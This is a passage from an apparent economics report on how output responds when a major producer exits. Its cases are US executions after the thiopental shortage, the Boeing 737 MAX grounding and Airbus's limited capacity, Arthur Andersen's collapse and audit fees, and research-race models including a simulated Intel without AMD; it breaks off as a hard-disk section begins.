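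Lawsuits had stopped executions in some states before the drug ran out. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that California had 718 prisoners on death row in January 2011, but litigation had kept it from executing anyone for five years. The state tried to execute a prisoner in September 2010 but failed, partly because of the litigation and partly because its last few grams of thiopental were expiring. The shortage also created new lawsuits. Florida expected legal challenges to any new combination of drugs, according to *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure*. Some of the delay that seems to come from the courts therefore resulted from Hospira's exit.

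Falling death sentences are a weaker explanation for the decline in executions than they seem. Courts passed 325 death sentences in 1986, the peak year, and 23 in 2025, but a drop in sentences takes decades to affect executions. Florida and Texas executed two men on the same day in November 2026, aged 71 and 70, for murders committed in 1991 and 1996. There were still 2,024 prisoners on death row in October 2025, enough for more than 40 years of executions at that year's pace. More likely, death sentences and executions both fell because prosecutors, juries and governors were less willing to use the death penalty.

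### What the later rise shows

The annual total stayed between 22 and 25 from 2017 to 2019, then fell to 17 in 2020 and 11 in 2021, during the pandemic. It recovered to 18, 24 and 25 in the next three years, then jumped to 47 in 2025, one more than in 2010. In 2026 there had been 38 executions by the evening of 19 November, according to KSL's *Florida conducts record 20th execution of 2026* (2026), and three more by 5 December.

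Thiopental had not come back, so other drugs and methods must have been enough for that many executions. The most direct link between supply and executions is in the federal prisons. In the summer of 2019 the Justice Department announced it had found a source of pentobarbital, and scheduled five executions. It carried out 13 in the last six months of President Trump's first term. But the department had looked for the drug because the administration wanted executions to resume, so the supply was as much a result of that decision as a cause of the executions.

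Florida accounts for most of the rise since 2024. It executed 19 people in 2025 and 21 in 2026 through 5 December, more than half the national total, according to Pantazi's *U.S. military executes Fort Hood shooter by firing squad* (2026). The other states together executed 28 in 2025, close to the 25 for the whole country in 2024, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida’s Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025*. Florida's governor alone decides when to sign a death warrant, while in most states courts and prosecutors set the dates. Florida had to rewrite its procedure in 2011 but now executes more people than ever, still with three drugs but with a different anaesthetic. Because its government wanted executions, the shortage hindered the state for a few years at most.

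New methods have added few executions so far. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, and one nitrogen execution in 2025 took nearly 40 minutes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). Five states allow firing squads, and in April 2026 the Justice Department told federal prisons to add them, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department to allow firing squads for executions* (2026). But lethal injection accounted for 1,475 of the 1,666 executions from 1977 to May 2026, gas for 19 and firing squads for six. After 2011, prisons mostly switched to another drug for lethal injection rather than to another method.

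The replacements cost more and may be less reliable. NBC News reported that Texas prison records list drug payments of more than $775,000 from October 2024 on, and that several other states have paid far above the wholesale price of pentobarbital. These prices have not attracted large manufacturers, which refuse to sell to prisons at any price, so the money goes to small suppliers. Prison Legal News' *Texas Executioners Playing Fast and Furious to Obtain Lethal Drugs* reports that from 2019 to at least late 2023 Texas bought from a pharmacy near San Antonio where inspectors had recorded more than a dozen violations in ten years, including unclean facilities. In November 2026 Indiana lawmakers asked their governor to postpone an execution because of concerns about the drug's supplier, but the state went ahead.

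## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Hospira had no competitor in thiopental, but Boeing, the American aircraft maker, has a rival of its own size in the European company Airbus. The two make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. In March 2019 regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, the newest version of Boeing's bestselling jet, after two crashes killed 346 people, according to WNYC's *Boeing Will Suspend Production Of 737 Max Jetliners In January*. Airlines could not fly the ones they had, and Boeing could not deliver new ones. Until American regulators lifted the ban in November 2020, Airbus made the only close substitute.

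### Deliveries in 2018 and 2019

The 2018 figures come from Boeing (2019) and Airbus (2019), and the 2019 figures from Boeing (2020) and Airbus (2020). The 737 and the A320 family are single-aisle jets, which fly most short and medium routes. Widebodies have two aisles and mostly fly long routes.

| Aircraft delivered | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 | 580 | 127 | −453 |
| Other Boeing jets | 226 | 253 | +27 |
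| Airbus A320 family | 626 | 642 | +16 |
| Airbus A220 | 20 | 48 | +28 |
| Airbus widebodies | 154 | 173 | +19 |
| Both companies | 1,606 | 1,243 | −363 |

Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft in 2019 than in 2018 and Airbus delivered 63 more, so combined deliveries fell by 23% and the simple replacement share was 15%. That share overstates how much Airbus replaced the MAX, because it counts extra widebodies, which are not substitutes for a 737, and extra deliveries of the A220, a smaller jet. Much of the A220's increase arose because Airbus took over the programme in July 2018, so its figure for that year covers only six months. Deliveries of the A320 family, which competes directly with the MAX, rose by 16, equal to 3.5% of the fall in 737 deliveries.

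Airbus was also growing before the grounding. Excluding the A220, its deliveries rose by 62 in 2018 but by only 35 in 2019, and in October 2019 it cut its target for the year to around 860 (Airbus, 2019). The grounding therefore seems to have led to no extra Airbus deliveries in its first year. The Cournot model would have predicted a replacement share of a half if both firms could have expanded freely.

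Boeing would probably have grown too. It had raised 737 production to 52 a month in mid-2018, or 624 a year, so the true shortfall in 2019 was closer to 500 aircraft than to 453.

The comparison has to stop at the end of February 2020, because the pandemic then removed most of the demand for new jets. Boeing delivered 157 aircraft in 2020, 59% fewer than in 2019, but part of that drop came from lower widebody deliveries, which Boeing (2021) attributes to COVID-19 and production problems with its 787. Airbus had planned to deliver about 880 aircraft that year and has not delivered that many in any year since. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of Boeing's lost output Airbus would have replaced in the second year of the grounding without the pandemic.

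### Why Airbus could not fill the gap

At the end of 2018 Airbus had a backlog of 7,577 aircraft that customers had ordered but not yet received, which would have taken nine and a half years to build at that year's pace. Boeing had a backlog of seven years. A long backlog suggests that a maker is already producing about as much as it can, since delivering sooner would mean getting paid sooner. When every maker in an industry has a long backlog, none has spare capacity, and one firm's exit will at first reduce total output by nearly all of that firm's production.

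The date of the first free delivery slot is a better measure than the backlog, because airlines plan their fleets years ahead and some don't want their aircraft any sooner. In February 2020 Airbus had no free slots for the A320 family until 2024, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *With the 737 Max Grounded, Airbus Can’t Build Planes Fast Enough*. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, gave a later date in AP's *Airbus CEO sees no short-term benefit from Boeing MAX woes*, saying that the A320 was "sold out through 2025 roughly". An airline expecting a MAX in 2019 would have waited at least four years for an Airbus.

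Most airlines therefore kept their place in Boeing's queue. Cancelling could also cost them their upfront payments, and many prefer to fly one maker's aircraft because it simplifies crew training and maintenance. Ryanair, one of Boeing's largest customers, was willing to discuss an order with Airbus, but the wait was too long. Boeing's net orders (new orders less cancellations) fell from 893 in 2018 to minus 87 in 2019, while those of Airbus rose only from 747 to 768, so most of the lost orders did not move to Airbus, at least that year.

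Airbus could not shorten its queue quickly either. It was making about 60 A320-family jets a month, a rate it had planned before the grounding, and intended to reach 67 by 2023. The increase would add 84 jets a year, less than two months of 737 production at Boeing's old rate. At that pace of expansion, Airbus would have needed more than 20 years to replace all 737 production. A permanent exit would surely have made Airbus expand faster, but new assembly lines take a long time to add capacity. Airbus also planned to convert a line that had built the A380, its largest jet, but Bloomberg Businessweek expected no additional capacity from it until the middle of the decade.

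Shortages of parts and know-how also held back Airbus's output. Faury said in April 2019 that the company was "limited by the supply chain", according to HMG Aerospace's *No advantage for Airbus due to MAX crisis*. Airbus also struggled with a new version of the A321, the longest member of the A320 family. The new version gives airlines more choice of cabin layout but takes more work to fit out. Airbus would have faced the same difficulty with more aircraft if it had taken on additional orders.

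The grounding freed few parts and workers for Airbus because Boeing went on using them. *Statement from Boeing CEO Dennis Muilenburg* announced in April 2019 that 737 production would fall only from 52 a month to 42, and for a while suppliers kept shipping parts at a higher rate. When Boeing later suspended production, it laid nobody off and gave the workers other tasks. A producer that expects to return has good reason to keep its staff and suppliers, so a temporary halt frees far fewer parts and workers than a permanent one.

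The MAX and the A320 also share few suppliers, Faury said. The main exception was CFM International, which makes the MAX's only engine and sells another version of it for the A320neo, the current generation of the A320. According to The Conversation's *Airbus again becomes the world's leading aircraft manufacturer*, CFM negotiated with Airbus for a larger share of A320neo engines to make up for lost MAX work. That could ease an engine shortage or merely take sales from Pratt & Whitney, the A320neo's other engine maker. The article also reports that hundreds of European firms that supplied both Airbus and Boeing lost money. If some of them cut staff or investment, the halt would have made expansion harder for Airbus.

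Asked whether Airbus was benefiting from the MAX crisis, its sales chief, Christian Scherer, answered "explicitly, clearly no" in Aviation Week's *Airbus Not Benefiting From Boeing’s MAX Crisis, Exec Says*. Airbus executives had reasons to play down any benefit, since it was awkward to profit from two fatal crashes and Washington had just imposed tariffs on their aircraft, but the delivery figures for 2019 support him.

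### Lost and delayed output

Boeing stopped delivering the MAX in March 2019 but kept building it. By December about 400 finished aircraft were in storage, and the company announced that it would suspend production from January 2020 so that it could deliver those first, according to Boeing (2019). Only the aircraft that Boeing never built count as lost output, because those it built on time and delivered two years late were delayed.

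Boeing delivered 127 737s in 2019 and had about 400 in storage, so it built about 527. The monthly production rates give a similar total of 539. At its old rate Boeing would have built 624, so it lost roughly 85 to 100 aircraft of output. About 400 more, or four fifths of the shortfall in deliveries, were only delayed. The suspension of production also eliminated the 104 aircraft that Boeing would have built in January and February 2020.

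Whether output fell in 2019 depends on when we count an aircraft. If we count aircraft when they leave the factory, Boeing made about 780 and Boeing and Airbus together made about 1,640, slightly more than in 2018. If we count them when airlines receive them, which is what matters to airlines and their passengers, output fell by 23%.

A delay still hurts airlines, although a late aircraft can serve for just as many decades. The grounding also affected jets that airlines already had, more than 350 of them according to DW. Together, those jets lost about 350 years of service in the year before the pandemic. The jets in storage, which Boeing had built at various times since March, lost roughly another 230.

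The stored aircraft probably also discouraged Airbus from replacing Boeing's lost output. They equalled more than six months of A320 production and could enter the market as soon as regulators allowed, so Airbus would have been expanding just before Boeing released them. Faury said in April 2019 that the grounding did not change the "mid- to long-term picture". After the ban ended, Boeing took several years to deliver the stored aircraft, because airlines recovered slowly from the pandemic and each aircraft needed work before delivery.

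### How airlines managed

Airlines could keep flying without new jets because they already had thousands of older ones. They postponed retirements, extended expiring leases and hired aircraft, sometimes with crews, from other carriers. The travel group TUI, for example, extended the leases on aircraft that its MAXs were due to replace and leased additional ones. Where this was not enough, airlines cancelled flights.

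Old aircraft work like a stockpile, and makers of vaccines and hospital drugs seldom have one nearly as large. An airline that wanted a MAX to replace a 20-year-old 737 could fly the old one for another year and lose only the MAX's savings on fuel and maintenance, but an airline that wanted a MAX to add a route had to find a spare aircraft or give up the route.

This cushion shrinks the longer a shortage lasts, because old aircraft need more repairs and airlines run out of idle ones. By 2024 airlines wanted more jets than they could get, and aviation consultant Richard Aboulafia told Fortune (2024) that the shortage would push up ticket prices.

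### Airbus's share after the pandemic

Airbus's market share rose mainly because Boeing delivered fewer aircraft, even though Airbus had time to expand.

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Total | Airbus's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 1,606 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 1,243 | 69% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 1,114 | 69% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 1,393 | 57% |
| 2026, January to October | 524 | 621 | 1,145 | 54% |

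The later figures come from Boeing (2025, 2026), Airbus (2026), The Brussels Times' *Airbus reports over €1 billion in net profit in third quarter* and, for 2026, Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026). Airbus delivered seven fewer aircraft in 2025 than in 2018, but its share of the two companies' deliveries was seven percentage points higher because their total was still 13% below its 2018 level.

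The grounding accounts for only part of this. The pandemic damaged suppliers, and Boeing had a second crisis in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a MAX in flight and the Federal Aviation Administration ordered the company to slow production. 737 production has still not returned to its 2018 rate of 52 a month. Boeing hopes to reach 47 in early 2027, and wing supply is one of the constraints.

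Airbus has had seven years since the grounding to raise output, and demand has been strong. Its backlog grew to 9,310 aircraft by September 2026, according to ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026). In the first nine months of that year it delivered 428 A320-family jets, six more than in the same months of 2019. It aims to build 70 to 75 a month by the end of 2027, and Airbus (2026) blamed the pace of the increase on Pratt & Whitney's engines.

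Faury said in October that engines would remain the main constraint in 2027, according to the German report *Airbus will 2027 keine A320neo-"Glider" bauen* (2026). Airbus has decided against building aircraft without engines and hoping to get more engines in 2028. Another assembly line would not increase deliveries, because the slowest supplier sets the lead time. Airbus has also taken over some of the work of Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied fuselages and wings to both Airbus and Boeing, at a cost of €235 million in the first nine months of 2026.

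Airbus may still beat its 2019 delivery record by seven aircraft if it meets its 2026 target of about 870. In *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December*, Corry (2026) calculates that this would take at least 160 deliveries in December. Airbus has never delivered more than 138 in a month.

### Barriers to a third maker

Long queues at Boeing and Airbus ought to attract a new manufacturer. The Canadian firm Bombardier tried to enter the market with the jet that became the A220. Cost overruns forced it to find a partner, and in February 2020 it left the programme altogether, leaving the jet in Airbus's range. Russia's MC-21 and China's C919 were both behind schedule at the time of the grounding.

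The C919 has since made the most progress. Its state-owned maker, COMAC, delivered the first one to China Eastern Airlines in December 2022. COMAC had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Boeing built more 737s than that in one month of 2018.

COMAC also needs foreign approval to sell widely abroad, and the European regulator has still not certified the C919. The regulator's pilots had almost finished their flight tests by July 2026 and had found no major hardware risks, but *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported that the approval date was unclear. The delay may also have slowed Airbus, as *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (NBR, 2026) linked late deliveries of its jets in China to the dispute over the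 C919's approval.

More certificates would not solve COMAC's supply problem. Its deliveries fell by 35% in 2026 as trade tensions between the US and China restricted its access to Western engines and avionics, according to CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*. CFM makes the engines for both the C919 and the MAX, so COMAC depends on a supplier that the established makers also need.

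Buyers also have a reason to keep Boeing in business rather than wait for a third maker. In 2020 Domhnal Slattery, then head of the jet-leasing company Avolon, said it would be "a disaster for everybody" if Boeing became an also-ran in single-aisle aircraft. In October 2026 Avolon ordered 140 737 MAX jets.

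## The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Accounting firms can expand much faster than Airbus could. Arthur Andersen was one of five firms that audited nearly every large American company. When it collapsed in 2002, its rivals took over almost all of its audits within about six months, largely by hiring the people who had been doing them.

In an audit, accountants from outside a company check whether its financial statements give a fair picture of its finances, so that investors don't have to rely on the managers' word. US laws passed in 1933 and 1934 require every company that sells shares to the public to have its accounts audited. In this section, output means the number of companies audited.

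Before the collapse, Arthur Andersen, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), Ernst & Young, KPMG and Deloitte & Touche together collected 97.3% of the audit fees that public companies paid, according to *Was It Market Power or Sarbanes-Oxley?* (Evans and Schwartz, 2011). Andersen audited about 2,400 public companies in the United States. It had 795 (16%) of the 4,875 clients in the sample used in *Competition for Andersen's Clients* (Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008), so the other firms had to take on about a fifth more clients to replace it.

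### How Andersen lost its clients

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that revealed large accounting problems in October 2001 and went bankrupt in December. In January 2002 Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron, and in March a federal grand jury indicted it for obstructing justice.

Fewer than 20 clients left Arthur Andersen in January and February combined. In March, 20 to 40 left each week, and about 80 left in the week after the trial began in May. The jury convicted the firm on 15 June. By 1 July it had only about 100 public clients, and on 31 August it stopped auditing public companies.

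Some clients probably stayed until spring because Andersen was still auditing their 2001 accounts. Changing auditors after the financial year has ended is hard because the new firm was not there to watch the company count its stock. Once those audits were finished, most companies did not need another full audit until early 2003, so the other firms had several months to find staff. By contrast, a hospital that runs out of cisplatin needs more within days.

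The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005 because the judge's instructions to the jury had been too vague. By then Andersen's staff and clients had gone to its competitors, so it had no audit business to return to. Connaught, by contrast, could go back to selling whooping cough vaccine in 1985 because it still had its plant.

### Where the clients went

Of the 1,085 former clients that GAO traced, the four remaining large firms won 938, or 87%, and 52 smaller firms shared the other 147. The large firms' clients held about 98% of all 1,085 companies' assets. Of the 86 companies with more than $5 billion in assets, only Global Crossing chose a smaller firm. The table's client figures come from GAO, and its office figures come from Kohlbeck and colleagues.

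| New auditor | Andersen offices taken over | Former Andersen clients | Average client assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young | 17 | 286 | $1.5 billion |
| KPMG | 15 | 272 | $2.4 billion |
| Deloitte & Touche | 7 | 221 | $3.0 billion |
| PwC | 0 | 159 | $3.9 billion |
| Smaller firms | a few, mainly serving private companies | 147 | $0.3 billion |

GAO followed only companies that had found a new auditor, so its figures exclude any that went without one. The best evidence on those companies is a review of company filings by Kohlbeck and colleagues. They found a handful of clients that apparently did not know they needed a new auditor until the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, told them in August 2002. The replacement share was therefore probably close to 100% by the end of the year.

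### Hiring whole offices

Deloitte, Ernst & Young and a smaller firm, BDO Seidman, talked to Andersen about buying its American audit business. None bought it, because a buyer might also have had to pay Andersen's debts to Enron's investors. Andersen then broke itself up. Most of its tax practice went to Deloitte and its consulting practice to KPMG.

Rivals took over the audit practice city by city, starting on 15 April, when KPMG took the Silicon Valley office. The rivals were hiring groups of people, though newspapers called the deals purchases. They reportedly paid Andersen $100,000 for each partner to release that partner from a non-compete agreement. Of the 65 offices that served public companies, the large firms took over 39, most in May and June.

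The rivals seem to have wanted Andersen's staff as well as its clients. A firm was more likely to take over an Andersen office if it already had an office in the same city and had won a lot of Andersen's business there. Such a firm would have had more audits than its own staff could do. PwC won the fewest clients and took over no offices, and said it was worried about Andersen's legal problems and about absorbing its culture.

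Companies did not have to follow their auditors, but many did. Of the 253 clients still with their offices when other firms took those offices over, 177 (70%) went to the firm that took over their office. Including clients who had already moved there, these firms ended up with 293 of the offices' 474 clients. That is 43% of the 674 clients in the part of the sample where the researchers knew what had happened to the office.

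Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, counted 226 companies that followed their audit team, out of 407 that moved to one of the four large firms. Their share of 56% is higher partly because they left out Houston, where none of the large firms took over the office, and New York and Chicago, where they could not tell which firm had. They assumed a company had followed its team if it chose the firm that took over the office that signed its last audit report. Audit partners told them the teams had stayed largely intact.

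Some companies cared enough about keeping their audit team to follow it to a new firm. Casella Waste Systems, for example, hired KPMG in May 2002 because it expected its auditors from Andersen's Boston office to go there. They joined PwC instead, so in June Casella replaced KPMG with PwC.

Companies whose accounts used more aggressive assumptions were more likely to follow their Andersen team, perhaps because a new auditor might have objected to those assumptions. Companies with a large outside shareholder were more likely to leave their Andersen team. Neither a company's size nor the length of its relationship with Andersen made a detectable difference.

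Much less information is available about the staff who did not move with an office. Mises Daily's *The Demise of Arthur Andersen*, a commentary published during the collapse, reported that the firm had laid off about 7,000 of its 26,000 employees when it had lost only 143 clients. Nobody seems to have published how many of them found work at other accounting firms.

### Why the audits moved so easily

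An audit firm mainly needs trained people. Andersen's rivals already had offices, software and established methods, so they could start using new staff almost at once. Andersen's accountants also knew their clients' businesses, accounting systems and past disputes, which a new team would have had to learn, so hiring them avoided much of the difficulty of changing auditors. In a GAO survey of large companies, 92% expected that change to be somewhat or very difficult.

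Arthur Andersen's conviction applied to the firm, so its accountants could keep auditing at other firms. By contrast, when inspectors halt production at a drug plant, the fault is usually in the plant itself, and a rival that bought it would have to repair it before selling anything made there.

The law also kept demand steady, because a public company has to buy an audit at any price. But steady demand cannot be the whole explanation, because it keeps output up only if someone can meet it. Demand for cancer drugs is about as steady, and hospitals still ran short.

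Entry barriers were as high as GAO's concentration figures suggested. Grant Thornton, the largest of the smaller firms, was less than a fifth of KPMG's size. GAO simulated mergers among smaller firms and found that the merged firms would still be too small to compete for the biggest clients. A new fifth firm was therefore very unlikely to appear, but this had little effect on the number of audits because the four remaining firms could expand. High concentration reduces output after an exit only if something also stops the remaining firms from growing or makes it profitable for them not to grow.

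Their growth may have pushed out some smaller clients. In 2002, the four firms audited 1,606 companies with less than $100 million in revenue, but by 2006 they audited only 794, according to GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). The total number of such companies hardly changed, so smaller accounting firms must have picked up the rest. Andersen's exit was probably only part of the reason, because the large firms were dropping clients they considered unprofitable or risky, and new rules were making each audit take longer.

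Rivals could hire Andersen's staff partly because the firm was breaking up and had little reason to keep them. A company that stays in business, such as an aircraft maker or an AI developer, can keep its employees, as Boeing did, and enforce its agreements with them.

### Did the exit raise audit fees?

Average audit fees for S&P 500 companies rose by 27% in 2002, just as Andersen disappeared. But Congress also responded to Enron and other scandals that year by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors and the companies they audit. The act limited the other services, such as consulting, that an auditor could sell to the same client. Some experts believe that firms had been undercharging for audits to win that more profitable work, so the limits alone may have raised fees.

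If fewer competitors had been the main cause of the fee increase, we would expect the companies that had to find a new auditor quickly to pay the most. Kohlbeck and colleagues compared fee changes from 2001 to 2002 at 4,754 companies, allowing for changes in size, debt, profits and other features. Fees rose by about 26% for companies that kept their auditor. The table shows how former Andersen clients that moved to another large firm differed from these companies.

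| Former Andersen clients | Companies in the group | Fee compared with companies that kept their auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Left before another firm took over their office, or before 15 April if none did | 279 | About the same |
| Went to the firm that took over their office | 177 | About the same |
| Went elsewhere after another firm had taken over their office | 76 | 12% higher |
| Left after 15 April an office that no large firm took over | 142 | 8% lower |

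Most former Andersen clients therefore paid no more than other companies did. *The effect of Enron, Andersen, and Sarbanes‐Oxley on the US market* concludes that the market for these clients was competitive. But companies that left another auditor in 2002 paid about 25% less than those that kept theirs, since a new auditor often offers a low price in the first year to win a client it hopes to keep. Andersen's clients mostly missed out on this discount, perhaps partly because a firm that had hired a company's old audit team didn't need to offer one. The 25% gap may also overstate their loss, because some of the other companies may have moved to smaller, cheaper firms.

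This comparison can't show whether losing a competitor raised fees for everyone, because companies that kept their auditor also had fewer alternatives. Feldman (2006), in *A Basic Quantification of the Competitive Implications*, found that fees rose along with concentration and suggested that the four remaining firms may have used their market power. But the law changed at the same time, and its effects are easy to confuse with those of concentration.

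Evans and Schwartz tried to separate the effects of concentration and Sarbanes-Oxley on audit fees, using data on several thousand companies from 2000 to 2006. Concentration varied between industries and over time, while the law applied to public companies in every industry. They followed the same companies from year to year to control for lasting differences between them. They found that concentration raised fees only for the biggest clients, and that Sarbanes-Oxley had a far larger effect. One costly part of the law, which requires auditors to report on a company's internal financial controls, took effect only in 2004, and average fees continued to rise afterwards. In a 2008 study using its own model, GAO also attributed the increase to factors other than concentration.

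Accountancy Age's *Big four control directly linked to higher audit fees* (2008) reports a London School of Economics estimate that the change from five large firms to four raised the average fee of listed companies by 2.4%, apart from the effect of changes in regulation. BDO Stoy Hayward, which competes with the four, paid for the research and had an interest in showing that they were too powerful, but the estimate is still small. If it also holds for American companies, the exit explains less than a tenth of the 27% rise in 2002. The evidence suggests that the exit raised fees slightly, mainly for the largest companies, and that the new rules and the extra work auditors did after the scandals raised them much more.

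### Fewer auditors to choose from

Large companies did lose some choice of auditor. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with five equal firms would score 2,000, and one with four would score 2,500. At the time, the US Justice Department regarded a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. After Andersen's collapse, GAO put the audit market at 2,566.

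In GAO's 2003 survey, 88% of large companies said they would not consider an auditor outside the Big Four, and 94% had three or fewer alternatives to their current one. Auditor independence requirements left some with fewer than three. GAO gave the hypothetical example of an oil company that uses one of the four as its auditor and a second for its internal audits. If a third does not want large oil clients, the company has only one firm left to switch to. In 2002, PwC and Ernst & Young together audited about 95% of the assets of listed petroleum companies.

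GAO found no evidence that price competition had weakened by 2003. It ran a model in which 5,448 industrial companies chose an auditor purely on price, and the four large firms won 64% of them, close to the 62% they actually audited. This shows that price competition could produce such a concentrated market, but firms using their market power might have similar shares.

By 2008 about 60% of large companies thought there was too little competition for their audits, while most small companies were satisfied with their choices. The four largest accounting firms still audited 98% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the same as in 2002. GAO warned that losing another large firm could make fees less competitive. Rivals could presumably hire that firm's staff too, but some clients would have no independent auditor of the size they wanted.

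## Processors and hard disks: exits where the output is technical progress

Every company needs its own audit, so the audits that Andersen's rivals took on added up. Discoveries don't add up in the same way, because if five companies each double the speed of a chip, buyers get chips that are only twice as fast. The industry may therefore lose no progress when a company that is behind exits, but the leader's exit can set it back to the level of the next most advanced company.

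In this section, output means the pace of improvement, such as how often the fastest chip on sale gets faster. The pace can rise while sales fall, or the reverse. Sales after an exit depend mostly on the remaining firms' capacity and prices, while the pace of improvement depends on how much they spend on research and how much a success would earn them. For example, a firm that loses its only competitor can raise its price, sell fewer units and spend some of the extra profit on research.

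Economists have argued about whether market power encourages innovation since 1942, when Joseph Schumpeter suggested that firms innovate in the hope of gaining it. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has little reason to replace a product that already makes money.

### Research races

The simplest models treat research as a race for a single prize, such as a patent. In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, n identical companies each pay a lump sum x at the start. The money buys a chance h of making the discovery in any given month, and a bigger sum buys a bigger chance. The companies' chances are independent of each other, so for small chances they add up, and the expected wait for the first success is

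expected wait = 1 / (n × h)

In a race where the winner takes the whole prize, an exit leads each remaining company to spend more, because a given sum is now more likely to win. The extra spending doesn't fully make up for the departed company's chance of making the discovery, so the discovery comes later.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption by having companies choose how much to spend each month and stop spending when one of them wins. Each company compares winning now with staying in the race, and staying is worth more when there are fewer rivals. After an exit, the remaining companies have less reason to hurry, so each spends less.

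Suppose one of three companies leaves, there is no interest, and a company's chance of success rises with the square root of its spending, so that it must spend four times as much to double its chance. The replacement share here is the fraction of the departed company's monthly chance of success that the other two make up.

| Assumption | Spending by each remaining company | Expected wait | Replacement share |
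|---|---|---|---|
| The others don't react | Unchanged | 50% longer | 0% |
| Lump sum (Loury) | 12.5% higher | 41% longer | 12% |
| Continuing spending (Lee and Wilde) | 31% lower | 80% longer | −33% |

The models give different results for individual effort, but in both the discovery comes later. In the Cournot model, two remaining firms would replace two thirds of the lost units, far more than in either race. Most industrial research probably lies between the two assumptions, since a laboratory is a lump-sum cost and its staff are a continuing one.

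A later discovery isn't always worse for society, because the companies in Loury's model spend too much on research. Each ignores how its own spending lowers the others' chances of winning. In the lump-sum example, the exit cuts total research spending by a quarter. Loury's model also lets new companies join as long as they expect a profit, and one new entrant here would restore the original pace.

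Both models assume that the racers are equally good, that they learn nothing from each other and that the race ends with one discovery. In most technology industries, though, companies copy each other and the winner of one race soon starts the next. Companies also have to sell the new product to people who bought the old one.

### Intel without AMD

Between 1993 and 2004 Intel and its smaller American rival AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Neither left the market, so Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, built a model of the industry and removed AMD from it.

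The data include 48 quarters of prices, production costs, market shares, research spending and chip speeds, along with household surveys of which processors people already owned. Intel spent 11% of its revenue on research and AMD 20%, though AMD's research budget was about a quarter of Intel's.

In the model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter. Research either makes the firm's chip 20% faster or fails, and a bigger budget makes success more likely. A firm that is behind advances more easily because it can learn from the leader. Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other, which helps explain how AMD kept up on a smaller budget. Consumers decide whether to buy or wait by comparing the new chips with the one they own and considering how quickly chips are improving and getting cheaper.

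Goettler and Gordon chose seven parameters, such as how much consumers care about speed, to make the model reproduce 15 features of the data. They then simulated the industry 10,000 times, with both Intel and AMD and with Intel alone.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fastest chip improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% | +4% |
| Average price | $194 | $297 | +53% |
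| Consumers who buy in a quarter | 18.8% | 14.3% | −24% |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | +101% |

Without AMD, chip speed doubles about every 18.3 months instead of every 19, but far fewer people buy chips. With both firms in the market, 16.4% of consumers buy from Intel each quarter and 2.4% buy from AMD. Intel alone sells to only 14.3%, so the replacement share in units is about −90%. Consumers lose about $12 billion a year, because higher prices hurt them more than faster progress helps them. Their total loss is worth about as much as one year of progress. The industry's profits rise by about $16 billion a year, nearly a third more than consumers lose.

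Intel innovates faster without AMD because processors are durable. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older computer. People who own a good chip have no reason to buy another until a much better one comes out, so a monopolist still competes with the chips it has already sold. Intel also earns more from each upgrade when AMD is gone. Consumers wait longer before buying, and their new chip is on average 410% faster than their old one, compared with 261% with AMD in the market.

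Without AMD, Intel would spend twice as much on research as the two firms do together, but the industry would make only 4% more progress. This is because extra spending brings diminishing gains, and the industry would also lose AMD's research, which achieves a lot for its cost.

A stronger competitor would have slowed progress further in this model. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with a copy of Intel, the price fell to $147 and the chance of an improvement to 50%, because the price war left too little profit to pay for research. They also simulated shutting AMD out of part of the market, which AMD had accused Intel of doing. (Intel settled those claims in 2009 for $1.25 billion.) Progress was fastest when AMD could reach only half of consumers, at 4.8% above the level with full competition.

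The result depends on several features of the industry:

- If many more buyers were buying their first computer, a monopolist could sell to them without improving its chips, and two firms would make faster progress than one.
- Two firms are also faster if consumers care a lot about speed and little about price. The estimates for processors are far from that case.
- If rivals learned 30–40% as much from each other as the model estimates, two equally strong firms would beat the monopolist, by up to 11%. If they learned nothing, they would compete fiercely at first, but eventually one would give up and the other would slow down.
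- The firms must think ahead. If they set prices without considering that a sale today means one less customer tomorrow, two firms innovate slightly faster than one.

A 4% difference is also small beside the model's errors. For example, the model predicts an average price of $123 for AMD, when the actual figure was $100. The simulation therefore gives good reason to doubt that losing AMD would have slowed Intel much, but weaker reason to believe that Intel would have sped up. It also assumes that AMD never existed, so it leaves out the possibility that Intel could have hired AMD's engineers after a real exit.

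### Hard disks, from a dozen makers to three

The number of companies making hard disks, the magnetic drives that store data in computers, fell from about a dozen in 1996 to three by 2016: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) uses this period to estimate how competition affects innovation.

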